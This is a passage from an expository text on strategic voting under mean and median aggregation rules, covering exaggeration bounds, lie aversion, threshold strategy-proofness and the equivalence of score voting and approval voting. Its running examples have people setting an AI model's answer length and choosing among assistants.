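Yamamura showed that little of this is special to averages. He considers rules that treat people alike, can produce every value on the scale, change without jumps, and always give a higher result when someone raises their report. Under any such rule, the equilibrium result is the median of the ideal points and n − 1 fixed numbers. These numbers are the results when one person reports the top of the scale and everyone else the bottom, when two people report the top, and so on up to n − 1 people.

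If the assistant's maker squares the average before setting the length, the fixed numbers for five people become 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64 instead of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the first group, three people still report 0 and two still report 1, but the result is 0.16. By choosing a different curve, the maker can obtain any increasing set of fixed numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Yamamura also reports that he and Kawasaki used a potential function to show that groups whose members adjust their reports one at a time reach the equilibrium under all such rules based on the average.

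The median rule falls outside this class, because raising a report often leaves the median unchanged. It has equilibria that make little sense. For example, if all five people report 0.90, no one person can change the median, so these reports are an equilibrium even though nobody wants a length above 0.50. Honest reporting is a best response for each person whatever the others do, but it isn't the only one. Yamamura therefore sees a case for rules such as the average, which encourage people to exaggerate but have only one equilibrium result. However, once people report strategically, no rule in his class can produce the average of their honest reports.

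## How far exaggeration moves the result

Under the mean rule, the average of strategic reports rarely equals the average of honest ones. In a large group with equal weights, a short equation gives the strategic result using only the distribution of people's ideal points along the scale.

### The average becomes a headcount

Let F(y) be the share of people with ideal points at or below y, so 1 − F(y) is the share who want more than y. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result reports 1 and everyone who wants less reports 0. The result is therefore at least the share of people who want more than it and at most the share who want at least that much.

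In the second group of five, the result was 0.35. One person in five wanted more than that and two in five wanted at least that much, and 0.35 does lie between 0.20 and 0.40. If everyone has a different ideal point, the two shares differ by at most 1/n, which is a millionth in a group of a million. For practical purposes they are the same number, and the result has to equal it:

y = 1 − F(y)

This is the large-group form of Renault and Trannoy's median formula. It has only one solution, because the left side rises from 0 to 1 along the scale while the right side falls from 1 to 0. For example, if ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, F(y) is 2y in that range and the solution is one third, which is also the share of people whose ideal points are above one third. Honest reports would average 0.25.

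The strategic average therefore depends only on how many people are on each side of the result, not on how far they are from it. If everyone in the upper third of this example came to want 1, the honest average would rise from 0.25 to 0.44, but the strategic result would stay at one third. A change of mind affects the result only if it takes a person across it, and a move from 0.33 to 0.34 then has the same effect as a move from 0 to 1.

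This removes one of the main reasons for choosing the mean. When the two people who wanted longer answers changed their ideal points to 0.90 and 1, the honest mean rose, but the strategic result stayed at 0.40. The two still have more influence than under the median rule, but because there are two of them, not because they feel strongly.

With unequal weights, the result equals the share of total weight held by people who want more than the result. For an earmarked tax, this is the share of the revenue that those taxpayers pay. Renault and Trannoy show that the simple equation still holds if weights differ but are unrelated to ideal points. If they are related, the result can change considerably. For example, if ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each person's tax payment is proportional to their ideal point, the honest weighted average is 0.67 and the strategic result is 0.62.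 With equal weights, both would be 0.50.

### The largest possible gap

The honest average, m, alone limits what the strategic result can be. If the result is y, then a share y of the people want more than y. The honest average is lowest when those people want only a little more than y and everyone else wants 0, which makes it y × y. It is highest when those people want 1 and everyone else wants just under y, which makes it y + (1 − y) × y. So m must lie between y² and 2y − y².

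Turning this around gives Renault and Trannoy's bounds:

1 − √(1 − m) ≤ y ≤ √m

If the honest average is 0.5, the strategic result lies between 0.29 and 0.71. These bounds cannot be tightened, because some distributions of ideal points give results arbitrarily close to each one.

Renault and Trannoy put the largest possible gap between the honest average and the result at 0.21, reached when the honest average is one half. Their bounds allow a larger one. If half the people want 0 and the other half want 0.5, the honest average is 0.25. The second half all report 1 and get the 0.5 they want, so the gap is 0.25.

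Near the ends of the scale, the gap between the honest average and the strategic result gets smaller in absolute terms but can be very large in proportion. If 10% of people want 0.10 and the rest want 0, the honest average is 0.01 and the strategic result is 0.10, ten times as much.

### Who has room to exaggerate

The direction of the gap depends on how far people can move their reports. Someone with an ideal point of 0.4 who wants a higher result can raise their report by 0.6, whereas someone at 0.1 who wants a lower result can lower theirs by only 0.1. People whose ideal points are far from the endpoint they report have the most room to exaggerate, and if the honest average is low, these are usually the people who want a higher result.

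When F(y) = √y, most people want low values, but a long tail of people want more. A quarter have ideal points below 0.06, and half have them below 0.25. The honest average is 0.333, and solving y = 1 − √y gives a strategic result of 0.382.

At that result, 38.2% of people want a higher one. Their ideal points average 0.67, so reporting 1 raises their reports by 0.33 on average and the result by 0.127. The other 61.8% have ideal points that average only 0.127, so reporting 0 lowers the result by 0.079. Overall, exaggeration raises the result by 0.049.

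Renault and Trannoy prove that the strategic result is never below the honest average if ideal points become steadily rarer from the bottom of the scale to the top, as they do here. Their proof plots 1 − F(y), the share of people who want more than each value y, so the area under the curve is the honest average. If ideal points become rarer towards the top, the curve lies below two straight lines, one from its starting point to the point on the curve at the strategic result, and one from there to its end. The area under the two lines equals the strategic result, so the honest average can't be larger. If ideal points become steadily more common towards the top, the curve lies above the lines, and the strategic result is never above the honest average. If the population is symmetric about the middle of the scale, people on both sides have equal room to exaggerate and the two results are the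 same.

How far people can exaggerate also depends on where the scale ends. If the form in this example accepted reports up to 2 while everyone kept the same ideal points, the honest average would still be 0.333. The strategic result would rise from 0.382 to 0.536, because people who want more could report higher numbers than before, while those who want less could not report lower ones.

### When only some people exaggerate

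So far everyone has been strategic, which is unlikely in a real group. Suppose a share p of people exaggerate, chosen at random, and the rest report their ideal points. If the exaggerators can tell roughly where the result will land, it becomes a blend of the honest average and the headcount:

y = (1 − p) × m + p × (1 − F(y))

The table applies this to the population with F(y) = √y and adds two cases in which everyone on one side exaggerates and everyone on the other is honest.

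| Who exaggerates | Result | Difference from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.333 | 0 |
| A random tenth | 0.342 | +0.008 |
| A random half | 0.365 | +0.031 |
| Everyone | 0.382 | +0.049 |
| Only those who want more than the result | 0.436 | +0.102 |
| Only those who want less than the result | 0.283 | −0.050 |

When a random half of the population exaggerates, the result moves nearly two thirds as far as it does when everyone exaggerates. The first exaggerators have more effect than the last because the result rises as more people exaggerate, leaving fewer people who want it higher.

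If only the people who want more exaggerate, the result is 0.436, and the gap is more than twice as large as when everyone exaggerates. When everyone exaggerates, the reports of 0 cancel part of the effect of the reports of 1. That offset is missing when the people who want less are honest, because they report the small numbers they actually want.

The side with more room to exaggerate can move the result at least as far by exaggerating alone as it moves when everyone exaggerates. For example, if universal exaggeration raises the result, then exaggeration by the upper side alone raises it at least as far. The side with less room may not be able to move the result that far on its own.

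An appeal for honesty could therefore backfire. If everyone in this population is exaggerating and the appeal persuades only the people who want a lower result, the result rises from 0.382 to 0.436, which is further from the honest average and worse for the people who were persuaded.

### Comparison with the median

The median rule is a natural benchmark because under it people have no reason to misreport, but the median of honest reports usually differs from their average. Renault and Trannoy consider exaggeration under the mean rule especially hard to defend if it moves the result further from the honest average than switching to the median would.

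Renault and Trannoy show in their work on minorities that, with equal weights and a large group, the strategic average always lies between the median and the middle of the scale. Suppose the median is 0.25. Half the people want more than 0.25, and half is a larger share than 0.25, so the result must be higher than 0.25. Fewer than half want more than 0.5, so the result must be lower than 0.5.

This matters most in divided groups. Renault and Trannoy give the example of a public budget for Arabic and Hebrew schools in a society where each person cares about only one kind. If 60% of people want all the money to go to one kind and 40% want it all to go to the other, the median rule gives the smaller group's schools nothing, while the mean rule gives them 40%. That is also the average of people's true preferences, because everyone's true preference is already at an extreme and can't be exaggerated.

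A minority can also gain when opinions are less divided. Suppose 30% of people have ideal points around 0.6 and the median of the whole population is 0.1. Renault and Trannoy prove that if the minority's share of the weight, here 0.3, lies between the overall median and the minority's median, switching from the median to the strategic average moves the result towards what the minority wants without going past its median ideal point.

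Neither the median nor the strategic average is always closer to the honest average. In the population with F(y) = √y, the median is 0.25, which is 0.083 below the honest average of 0.333, while the strategic average is only 0.049 above it. Renault and Trannoy also give a case where the median does better, in which 60% of people have ideal points spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40% have theirs at 0.4. The honest average is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and the strategic average is 0.40. The 40% can each raise their report by 0.6, while the others can lower theirs by only 0.2 on average, so the 40% get their ideal point.

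The honest average also limits the median. At least half the people want the median or more, so the median is at most twice the honest average. The same reasoning, measuring down from the top of the scale, gives a lower limit.

| Honest average | Possible strategic averages | Possible medians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
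| 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 1 |

When the honest average is between 0.25 and 0.75, the strategic average has a narrower range than the median, and that range lies entirely within the median's. A designer who expects opinion to be fairly central but knows nothing else about it therefore risks less with the mean, even if everyone exaggerates. When the honest average is below about 0.16 or above about 0.84, the median has the narrower range. A designer who knows the actual distribution of ideal points can calculate both results and compare them.

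*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that nobody in Francis Galton's weight-guessing experiment could have pulled the median towards their own estimate by misreporting it. People can pull an average towards their estimates by exaggerating, and if everyone reports an endpoint, the average shows only what share of them think the true value is higher than the result, not how large their estimates are.

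### What endpoint reports reveal

Suppose an observer sees that 40% of reports are 1 and 60% are 0. If everyone is strategic, 40% of people want more than 0.40 and the rest want less, but the honest average could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.64. The observer can't tell whether anyone has exaggerated, because a group in which 40% really want 1 and 60% really want 0 would submit the same reports. The result equals the share of people reporting 1 whenever all reports are 0s and 1s, so that match isn't evidence of exaggeration. In both cases, though, the observer knows that most people want less than 0.40.

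Reports between the endpoints are more informative, but only if the observer knows who is exaggerating. In the example where a random half exaggerate, about 20% of reports are 1 and 30% are 0. The other half are honest and average 0.333, so an observer who ignored the endpoint reports would recover the honest average. When only those who want more exaggerate, 34% of reports are 1 and the rest, which are honest, average 0.145. Ignoring the endpoint reports then gives an answer further from the honest average than the distorted result of 0.436.

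The two cases look different on a chart. In the one-sided case, nobody reports anything between 0.436 and 1, and a gap that starts exactly at the result would be an unlikely coincidence if everyone reported honestly. The gap suggests that the people reporting 1 are exaggerating, but the chart doesn't show by how much, since their ideal points could be anywhere above 0.436.

A lack of endpoint reports doesn't prove that people are honest either. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had people in a laboratory divide a fixed budget among several projects. Under the mean rule, participants behaved as predicted in equilibrium when the equilibrium strategy was easy to identify. When the strategy is harder to work out, people who want to shift the result may submit moderate reports because they can't see how to do it.

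Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by assigning the ideal points themselves. Marchese and Montefiori (2011) did this in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, which let them compare each person's report with that person's assigned ideal point. According to Renault and Trannoy, the experiment found no strong misreporting, and the result seemed to fall between the honest and the strategic ones. The result alone could not have shown why, because a few people exaggerating fully and many people exaggerating slightly can produce the same average.

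## What a small cost of exaggerating changes

The argument that people will report endpoints assumes that exaggerating has no cost. That assumption matters most in a very large group, where a person gains very little by exaggerating. Some economists have measured this gain and treat large averages as nearly safe from misreporting. Renault and Trannoy studied the same rule and found that almost everyone in a large group reports an endpoint. Both findings are correct, and the cost of exaggerating determines which one describes a particular group.

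### How little one person can gain

Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, weaken the requirement that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their favourite result. A rule is threshold strategy-proof if, once the group is large enough, nobody can gain more than a small set amount by misreporting. They assume a limit on how fast a person's satisfaction changes as the result moves. If satisfaction falls with the squared distance between the result and the person's favourite, on a scale from 0 to 1, that rate is at most 2. One report moves the mean of n reports by at most 1/n, so nobody can gain more than 2/n by misreporting. Someone who ignores gains below 0.001 therefore has no reason to misreport in a group of 2,000 or more.

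For rules that treat people alike, Peters and colleagues prove that this property is equivalent to each person's influence shrinking to zero as the group grows. They also derive a lower bound on the group size it requires. With at least five people, the mean is the only rule that attains this bound, treats people alike and gives a unanimous group what it wants.

Their theorem covers several dials at once, but a short argument for one dial shows why the mean does so well. Suppose a rule respects unanimity and lets each person move the result by at most 1/n of any change in their report. Take any set of reports and raise them all to 1. The result can rise by at most 1 minus the average report, and it must end at 1, so it started at the average or above. Similarly, lowering all the reports to 0 shows that it started at the average or below. The rule is therefore the mean. No limit tighter than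 1/n is possible, because the result must move by 1 when all n people move from 0 to 1.

The mean does better than the median here because Peters and colleagues do not assume single-peaked preferences, the condition under which the median is fully strategyproof. Suppose someone wants either very short or very long answers, and likes 0 best, 1 second and 0.5 least. The other four people report 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. An honest report of 0 gives a median of 0.5, while a report of 1 gives a median of 1. The same change happens in a group of a million and one if the others are split evenly between 0.5 and 1, so a large group doesn't limit the gain from misreporting.

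Azevedo and Budish proposed a related test, "strategy-proofness in the large". As Núñez and Pivato describe it in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, a rule passes if, as the population becomes infinite, honesty is a best response for a person who treats everyone else's reports as independent random draws from the same distribution. The mean passes because a single report has no effect in that limit. The median also passes, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

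Neither test predicts that people will be honest. If people ignore gains below 0.001, then in a group of 2,000 or more they have no reason to move from an honest report to an endpoint or back, so any set of reports is an approximate equilibrium. Núñez and Pivato attribute to Carroll (2013) the further claim that most people will vote sincerely if they expect to gain too little from doing otherwise. This is a psychological claim that needs separate evidence.

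Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, also warns that honesty is safe when a person's influence is exactly zero, but may not be even approximately safe when it is tiny. His example is a rule that provides less of a public good when everybody wants more of it. In any finite population, however large, people would have a reason to understate what they want.

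### Adding a cost to the model

Both findings fit into one model. Suppose a person dislikes a result that misses their ideal point t, and also dislikes submitting a report r that differs from t. They choose the report that minimises

v × (result − t)² + c × (r − t)²

Here v measures how much they care about the result and c how much misreporting bothers them. Let y₀ be the result if they report honestly. If they exaggerate by e, the result becomes y₀ + w × e, where w is their weight. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

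e = v × w × (t − y₀) / (c + v × w²)

As before, the report stops at the end of the scale if e would take it further. When c is 0, the formula reduces to (t − y₀) / w, the costless best response from earlier. When c is positive and the group is large, v × w² is negligible and the exaggeration is about (v × w / c) × (t − y₀), so it depends on the size of c compared with v × w.

Suppose a person in a group of a million has an ideal point of 0.55 and expects a result of 0.25, and v is 1. If c is 0.0001, they exaggerate by 0.003 and report 0.553. If c is 0.00000001, the formula gives an exaggeration of 30, so they report 1, the highest possible value, which is an exaggeration of 0.45. The table shows how far this person exaggerates in groups of different sizes.

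| Group size | c = 0.01 | c = 0.0001 | c = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.297 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.45 |

With c at 0.0001, misreporting by the whole length of the scale bothers a person as much as a result that misses their ideal point by 0.01 of that length. On a scale from 0 to 1,000 words, the miss is 10 words. With c at 0.00000001, the miss is a tenth of a word. In a group of a million, the endpoint is a person's best report only if they are almost completely indifferent to misreporting.

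When everyone has the same weight, v and c, and nobody reaches an endpoint, each person's equilibrium exaggeration is v × w / c times the amount by which their ideal point exceeds the result. The average exaggeration is therefore v × w / c times the amount by which the honest mean exceeds the result. But it is also the amount by which the result exceeds the honest mean. These two quantities have opposite signs unless both are zero, so the result is the honest mean even though almost everyone exaggerates a little.

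The distortion starts when people's reports reach the end of the allowed range and they can't exaggerate any further. The next table uses the five people choosing an answer length, whose honest mean is 0.25 and whose equilibrium without a cost of exaggerating is 0.40. The third column gives the cost that leads to the same result in a group of a million, with 200,000 people at each of the five ideal points.

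| v × w / c | c in the group of five | c in the group of a million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.000004 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.00000025 | 0.361 |
| 11 or more | 0.018 or less | 0.00000009 or less | 0.40 |

For the result to stay at the honest mean, people in the group of five must mind misreporting almost as much as they mind a bad result, while in the group of a million an aversion 200,000 times weaker is enough.

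When discomfort grows with the square of the exaggeration, a very small exaggeration causes almost none, so people who want a different result always exaggerate slightly. If every misreport, however slight, caused the same discomfort, people would either be fully honest or exaggerate as far as was useful. For the person at 0.55 in the group of a million, reporting 1 reduces their dissatisfaction by only 0.00000027, so any fixed discomfort larger than that would keep them honest.

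However, a preference for honesty that only breaks ties is not enough to prevent exaggeration. Núñez and Pivato describe a kind of partial honesty, proposed by Dutta and Sen in 2012, in which a person tells the truth unless doing so leads to a worse outcome. Under the mean rule, honesty nearly always leads to a very slightly worse outcome, so such a person would still report an endpoint.

### Evidence that people dislike lying

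Economists have measured people's reluctance to lie with an experiment in which a participant privately observes a random outcome, such as a die roll, and reports it to the experimenter, who pays more for some reports than for others. Nobody can check an individual report, but the experimenter knows what the average would be if everyone told the truth. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If participants earned one euro per spot on a die, that would mean an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone told the most profitable lie.

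Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to separate the possible explanations. Their evidence points to two main motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest.

These amounts are far larger than the stakes in a large average. Suppose someone would pay 100 euros to avoid a result at the opposite end of the scale from their ideal point, and one cent to avoid misreporting by the whole scale. Then c is 0.0001 times v, and in a group of a million they exaggerate by at most 0.01. The person at 0.55 would find it worthwhile to report the endpoint only if their discomfort were worth less than a hundredth of a cent. People who turn down real money to avoid lying probably have a larger c than that.

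The squared-cost model predicts that people lie more as the payment rises, which doesn't fit well with Abeler and colleagues' finding that the reluctance to lie persisted when payments were 500 times higher. People may differ more than the model allows, with some who hardly ever lie and others who lie readily. If so, the average cost is a poor guide to the result, because people with no cost still report an endpoint. In the previous section's population with F(y) = √y, a random quarter of people exaggerating freely would raise the result from 0.333 to about 0.352.

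It is also unclear how much of this reluctance carries over to a rating form. A die shows a particular number, and reporting another is plainly a lie. A form that asks "What length would you like?" is similar, since someone who wants 0.55 and enters 1 has given a false answer. But when a form asks people to award points, there may be no true number to misstate. *Vote with your head* notes that people often portray strategic voting as lying, and argues that lie-averse voters will therefore almost always vote sincerely. Someone who sees the form as a ballot or a bargaining tool may feel no such reluctance.

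Being seen as honest matters less if nobody sees the reports. If others do see them, a report of 1 looks suspicious when few people could plausibly want 1, but it attracts no attention on a form where half the reports are at an endpoint.

### What could bring exaggeration back

A tiny weight discourages exaggeration only because it makes v × w small. Anything that raises v × w, or gives people a reason unrelated to the result to report an endpoint, can undo this effect.

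People may care about the effect on everyone else. *Altruism and Voting* studies this in elections, where a selfish voter has almost no reason to turn out. An altruistic voter weighs the cost of voting against the expected benefit to society, so the perceived benefit of a vote grows in proportion to the size of the electorate. When reports are averaged, v grows with the number of people in the same way. If the person at 0.55 cares about each of the million people's dissatisfaction a thousandth as much as their own, v rises from 1 to about 1,001. With c at 0.0001, their exaggeration would be 3 instead of 0.003, so they report 1.

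This calculation assumes that the altruist thinks 0.55 is best for everybody. An altruist who accepts other people's ideal points wants the result that minimises the total squared distance to them, which is the honest mean. This altruist has no reason to exaggerate while others are honest, and if others exaggerate, will pull the result back towards that mean. Caring about the group therefore leads to endpoint reports mainly when people are convinced they know what is good for others. *Altruism and Voting* allows for this by letting a voter's ideology determine what counts as welfare.

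People may also think of themselves as part of a camp. Suppose 40% of the group want 0.55 and decide together how to report. Their joint weight is 0.4, and with c at 0.0001 the formula gives an exaggeration of about 0.75, so all of them report 1. Each member still moves the result by at most a millionth, but they are deciding on the whole camp's reports. Hellwig suggests that such coordination may explain why people vote at all when a single vote has practically no effect.

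For this reason, he asks that a rule for large populations be safe against groups as well as individuals. The honest mean isn't, because any group that wants a higher result can gain by exaggerating together. With single-peaked preferences, Hellwig shows that the safe rules depend on how many people want to move up from each setting, but not on how far they want to go. They work like a series of votes on whether to go higher, in which the share of votes needed may rise with the setting but never fall. In a large group, the costless equilibrium of the mean rule has this form, with the share needed to move up from a setting equal to the setting itself.

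An endpoint may be easier to give than a careful score. With c at 0.0001, reporting 1 instead of 0.55 costs the person only about 0.00002, so even a small saving of effort could make it worthwhile. But someone who wants to save effort would pick the endpoint nearer their ideal point, even if the other would pull the result their way. A person with an ideal point of 0.45 who expects a result of 0.25 would report 1 to influence the result but 0 to save effort. If all five people choosing an answer length rounded this way, the result would be 0, or 0.20 if the person at 0.50 rounded up, far below the strategic result of 0.40.

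Finally, some people may enjoy making a strong statement. Suppose exaggerating brings a pleasure of b per unit. In a large group, this pleasure alone leads to an exaggeration of b / (2 × c), regardless of the group's size. If b and c are both 0.0001, the exaggeration is 0.5, enough to take the person at 0.55 to the endpoint. A person with a large weight would also have to consider that overshooting could push the result past the one they want. When the weight is tiny, only the discomfort of misreporting limits the exaggeration.

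Research on elections suggests that motives of this kind matter more as the electorate grows. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that the option voters regard as morally better can win a large election even if most eligible voters prefer the other one. Suppose a voter would gain 10 euros if the selfish option won and gets satisfaction worth 10 cents from voting for the fairer one. If the vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the election, a selfish vote is worth 1 euro on average, so the voter chooses the selfish option. If the chance is one in a thousand, a selfish vote is worth only 1 cent on average, so the voter chooses the fairer option.

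Feddersen and colleagues support the argument with laboratory experiments and give two reasons for the bias. First, a single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, which favours ethical behaviour among people who get satisfaction from it. Second, those people are more likely to turn out. Critics have called explanations of this type ad hoc, because a theorist can explain almost any vote by adding a moral payoff. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, responds by deriving the behaviour from a theory of how people judge risky outcomes for others when they want to see their own choices as moral.

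Under averaging, moral satisfaction can encourage either truthful or exaggerated reports. Someone who thinks it right to answer truthfully will report their ideal point, and loses little by doing so because their weight is tiny. Someone who thinks it right to stand up for a cause, such as a taxpayer deciding how much of their tax should go to charity, may get the same satisfaction from reporting 1. *Vote with your head* notes that many voters would find it painful to desert a party they love, even to keep out one they detest. Such loyalty discourages strategic voting in an election but encourages exaggeration under averaging, because a loyal supporter can help their side most by reporting more of what they already want.

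### Adding a cost on purpose

If a small cost can keep people honest, a designer might try to create one. Núñez and Pivato propose random checks for large elections. The usual rule normally picks the winner, but with a small probability q the organisers draw one voter and two options at random and choose the one that voter ranked higher. A voter who misreported may then get the option they like less. They show that q can shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, if voters believe the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/n.

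The idea works much less well for a dial under the mean rule. Suppose that with probability q the group ignores the average and one randomly chosen person's report sets the dial. Each person has a q/n chance of being chosen this way, so exaggerating has the same expected cost as if c were q × v / n. But v × w is also v / n, so both shrink at the same rate as the group grows. In a large group, the exaggeration is about (1 − q) / q times the gap between the ideal point and the honest result.

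For a gap of 0.3, people still report an endpoint if the probability q of a check is 1%, and they still exaggerate by 0.3 if q is 50%. Reducing the exaggeration to 0.01 would require a q of about 97%, and the group would then hardly be using an average. The election result relies on a single vote almost never affecting the outcome, whereas under the mean rule every report affects it a little.

Rounding the average can make the situation like an election again. Suppose the assistant's settings are 0.01 apart, the expected average is 0.25, and people can predict it to within about 0.0005, as a million independent reports would allow. The nearest point at which the setting changes is 0.005 away, so a single report has almost no chance of changing it, and a small probability of a check is enough to deter exaggeration. Rounding does not help if people are unsure whether the average will be near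 0.20 or 0.30. A report then has a small chance of moving the setting by a full step, and its average effect is the same as without rounding.

Costs can also keep people from reporting at all. Müller and Puppe (2023), in *Strategy-proofness implies minimal participation under single-peakedness*, study rules that are strategyproof, treat people alike and respond when everyone moves their votes in the same direction. They show that if taking part has any positive cost, only one person takes part in the unique equilibrium outcome.

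The mean is not strategyproof, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it has a milder form of the problem. If the result stays near 0.25, a person at 0.55 who joins k other participants and reports 1 reduces their dissatisfaction by about 0.45 / k. If filling in the form adds 0.0001 to their dissatisfaction, they take part only when there are fewer than about 4,500 others. When a million people fill in a form, most of them must have another reason, such as payment, duty or a wish to be heard, and that reason may also influence the number they enter.

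## When the scores pick a winner instead of setting a number

Under the mean rule, every report moves the result a little. Groups also add up scores to choose one option from a list. The users of an AI service, for example, might score three assistants to decide which one they will all get. Each voter scores every option, and the option with the highest total wins. Political scientists call this evaluative voting or range voting. Approval voting is the special case in which voters give 1 to the options they approve of and 0 to the rest.

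If everyone scores every option, the option with the highest total also has the highest average, so this method differs from the mean rule only in its last step, which picks a winner instead of setting a number. That step changes the effect of one voter's scores, which nearly always leave the winner unchanged but very occasionally replace it.

### Why the best score is 0 or 1

One voter's scores can change the winner only if two options would otherwise be nearly tied for first place. Suppose a voter scores option A half a point above option B. This changes the winner from B to A if B would otherwise have led by less than half a point. In a group of a million, the lead could easily be anything up to several hundred points, so a lead of under half a point is about half as likely as a lead of under one point. The voter's chance of changing the winner is therefore proportional to the difference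 between the two scores. Below, "the chance of a tie" means this chance when the difference is one full point.

The expected benefit of a ballot is a sum over all pairs of options, in which each pair contributes

(difference between their scores) × (chance of a tie between them) × (difference between their values to the voter)

Collecting everything that multiplies B's score gives the benefit of each point given to B:

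benefit per point = sum over every other option of (chance of a tie with B) × (value of B − value of the other option)

The voter's own scores do not appear on the right-hand side, so the expected benefit is linear in each score. Each extra tenth of a point given to B changes the benefit by the same amount. If the benefit per point is positive, the best score is 1, and if it is negative, the best score is 0. A score in between is just as good only when the benefit per point is zero.

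Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, and the chances of a tie are 3 in a million between A and B, 1 in a million between B and C, and 1 in a million between A and C. The voter's benefit per point given to B, in millionths, is 3 × (6 − 10) + 1 × (6 − 0) = −6, so the voter gives B a 0. If the first two chances are swapped, the benefit is 1 × (6 − 10) + 3 × (6 − 0) = 14, so the voter gives B a 1.

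| Ballot (scores for A, B, C) | Benefit if A and B are more likely to tie | Benefit if B and C are more likely to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 22 | 14 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 16 | 28 |

The benefits are in millionths of a point of value. In both cases the honest ballot falls between the other two, and it can never beat both.

The voter's opinion of B is the same in both columns. Supporting B could make A, the voter's favourite, lose if the close race is between A and B, but it could keep out C, the worst option, if the close race is between B and C. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) show that in three-candidate elections under approval voting, voters approve of their second choice only if its value is above a threshold. That threshold depends mainly on which of these two close races is more likely. In the example, it is 7.5 in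 the first case and 2.5 in the second.

A voter who doesn't know which race will be close can treat all ties as equally likely. The benefit per point is then positive for every option worth more than the average option. Here the average is 5.33, so B gets 1.

The best ballot depends only on the ratios between the chances of the different ties. If every tie became a thousand times less likely, the best ballot would stay the same, but its benefit would be a thousand times smaller. In the first case, lowering B from 0.6 to 0 gains the voter only 3.6 millionths of a point, so a slight dislike of misreporting could outweigh the benefit, as it could under the mean rule.

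The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) also concludes that voters do best with endpoint scores, but it assumes that they want to minimise regret. After the election, a voter wishes they had given 1 to whichever of the top two options they preferred and 0 to the other, and their regret is the distance between those scores and the ones they gave. Expected regret is linear in the scores too, so the best scores are again 0 and 1.

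The two approaches can give different endpoints, because regret doesn't depend on how much is at stake in each race. Suppose a close race between A and B is more likely than one between B and C, by a ratio of 6 to 5. B is then more likely to be the less preferred of the top two, so the regret rule gives it 0. The expected-benefit rule gives it 1, because the voter values B 6 points more than C but values A only 4 points more than B.

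### Extremal ballots

If strategic voters give only the lowest or highest score, allowing scores in between may not change who wins. Núñez and Laslier prove this for large elections under any rule that adds up points (*Preference intensity representation*, 2014).

They call a ballot extremal if it doesn't give every option the same score, which would have the same effect as abstaining, and isn't a weighted average of other ballots the rule allows. Under score voting from 0 to 1, the ballot (1, 0.6, 0) is not extremal because it is 60% of (1, 1, 0) plus 40% of (1, 0, 0). The extremal ballots are those that give every option 0 or 1, except all 0s and all 1s. An extremal ballot need not express an extreme opinion. Someone whose favourite is a moderate candidate can cast one to support that candidate as strongly as the rule allows.

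The proof relies on the benefit being linear, which means that a mixture of ballots brings the same mixture of their benefits. The ballot (1, 0.6, 0) is a 60/40 mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so if it is a best response, the other two must be equally good. Suppose 1,000 voters with the same preferences all submit (1, 0.6, 0). If 600 of them switch to (1, 1, 0) and the other 400 to (1, 0, 0), none of them is worse off, and the totals are still 1,000 for A, 600 for B and 0 for C. The other voters therefore have no reason to change their ballots or their beliefs about which races are close. Núñez and Laslier repeat this step until nobody casts a mixed ballot, so every equilibrium has an equivalent one that contains only extremal ballots.

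Two rules with the same extremal ballots are therefore strategically equivalent, meaning that their equilibria have the same likely winners and the same beliefs about ties. Multiplying every score by ten also makes no difference, because it multiplies every total by ten. So score voting from 0 to 10, with any number of steps in between, is equivalent to approval voting.

The theorem also covers cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the options. A ballot that splits two points evenly is a mixture of two ballots that each give both points to one option. The extremal ballots give all the points to one option, so cumulative voting is equivalent to an election in which each voter names one option.

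Allowing new kinds of ballots can change the outcome only if some of them are extremal. Moving from an ordinary election to approval voting adds extremal ballots, because a voter can now give full support to two options at once, but adding half points to approval voting does not.

### What the result assumes about ties

The theorem uses a model from Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*. In their definition of equilibrium, voters act on their preferences and on their beliefs about which races are close, and the result of the election then justifies those beliefs. Núñez and Laslier take over these assumptions about ties:

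- Every pair of options has some chance of a tie for first place, however small.
- A voter's chance of changing the winner between two options is proportional to the difference between the scores, and it is the same in both directions.
- Ties among three or more options are so much rarer that voters can ignore them.
- All voters hold the same beliefs about the chances, and no voter's own ballot affects them.
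- If A has a higher expected total than B, then a tie between A and any third option is far more likely than a tie between B and that option. This is the ordering condition.

The linearity argument doesn't use the ordering condition, which requires voters' equilibrium beliefs to fit the expected totals. Read strictly, the condition allows tie chances as similar as 3, 1 and 1 in a million only when the expected totals are equal. If A is expected to finish ahead of B, and B ahead of C, then a tie between A and B is so much more likely than any other that the voter in the example gives B a score of 0, and would even if they valued B at 9.9.

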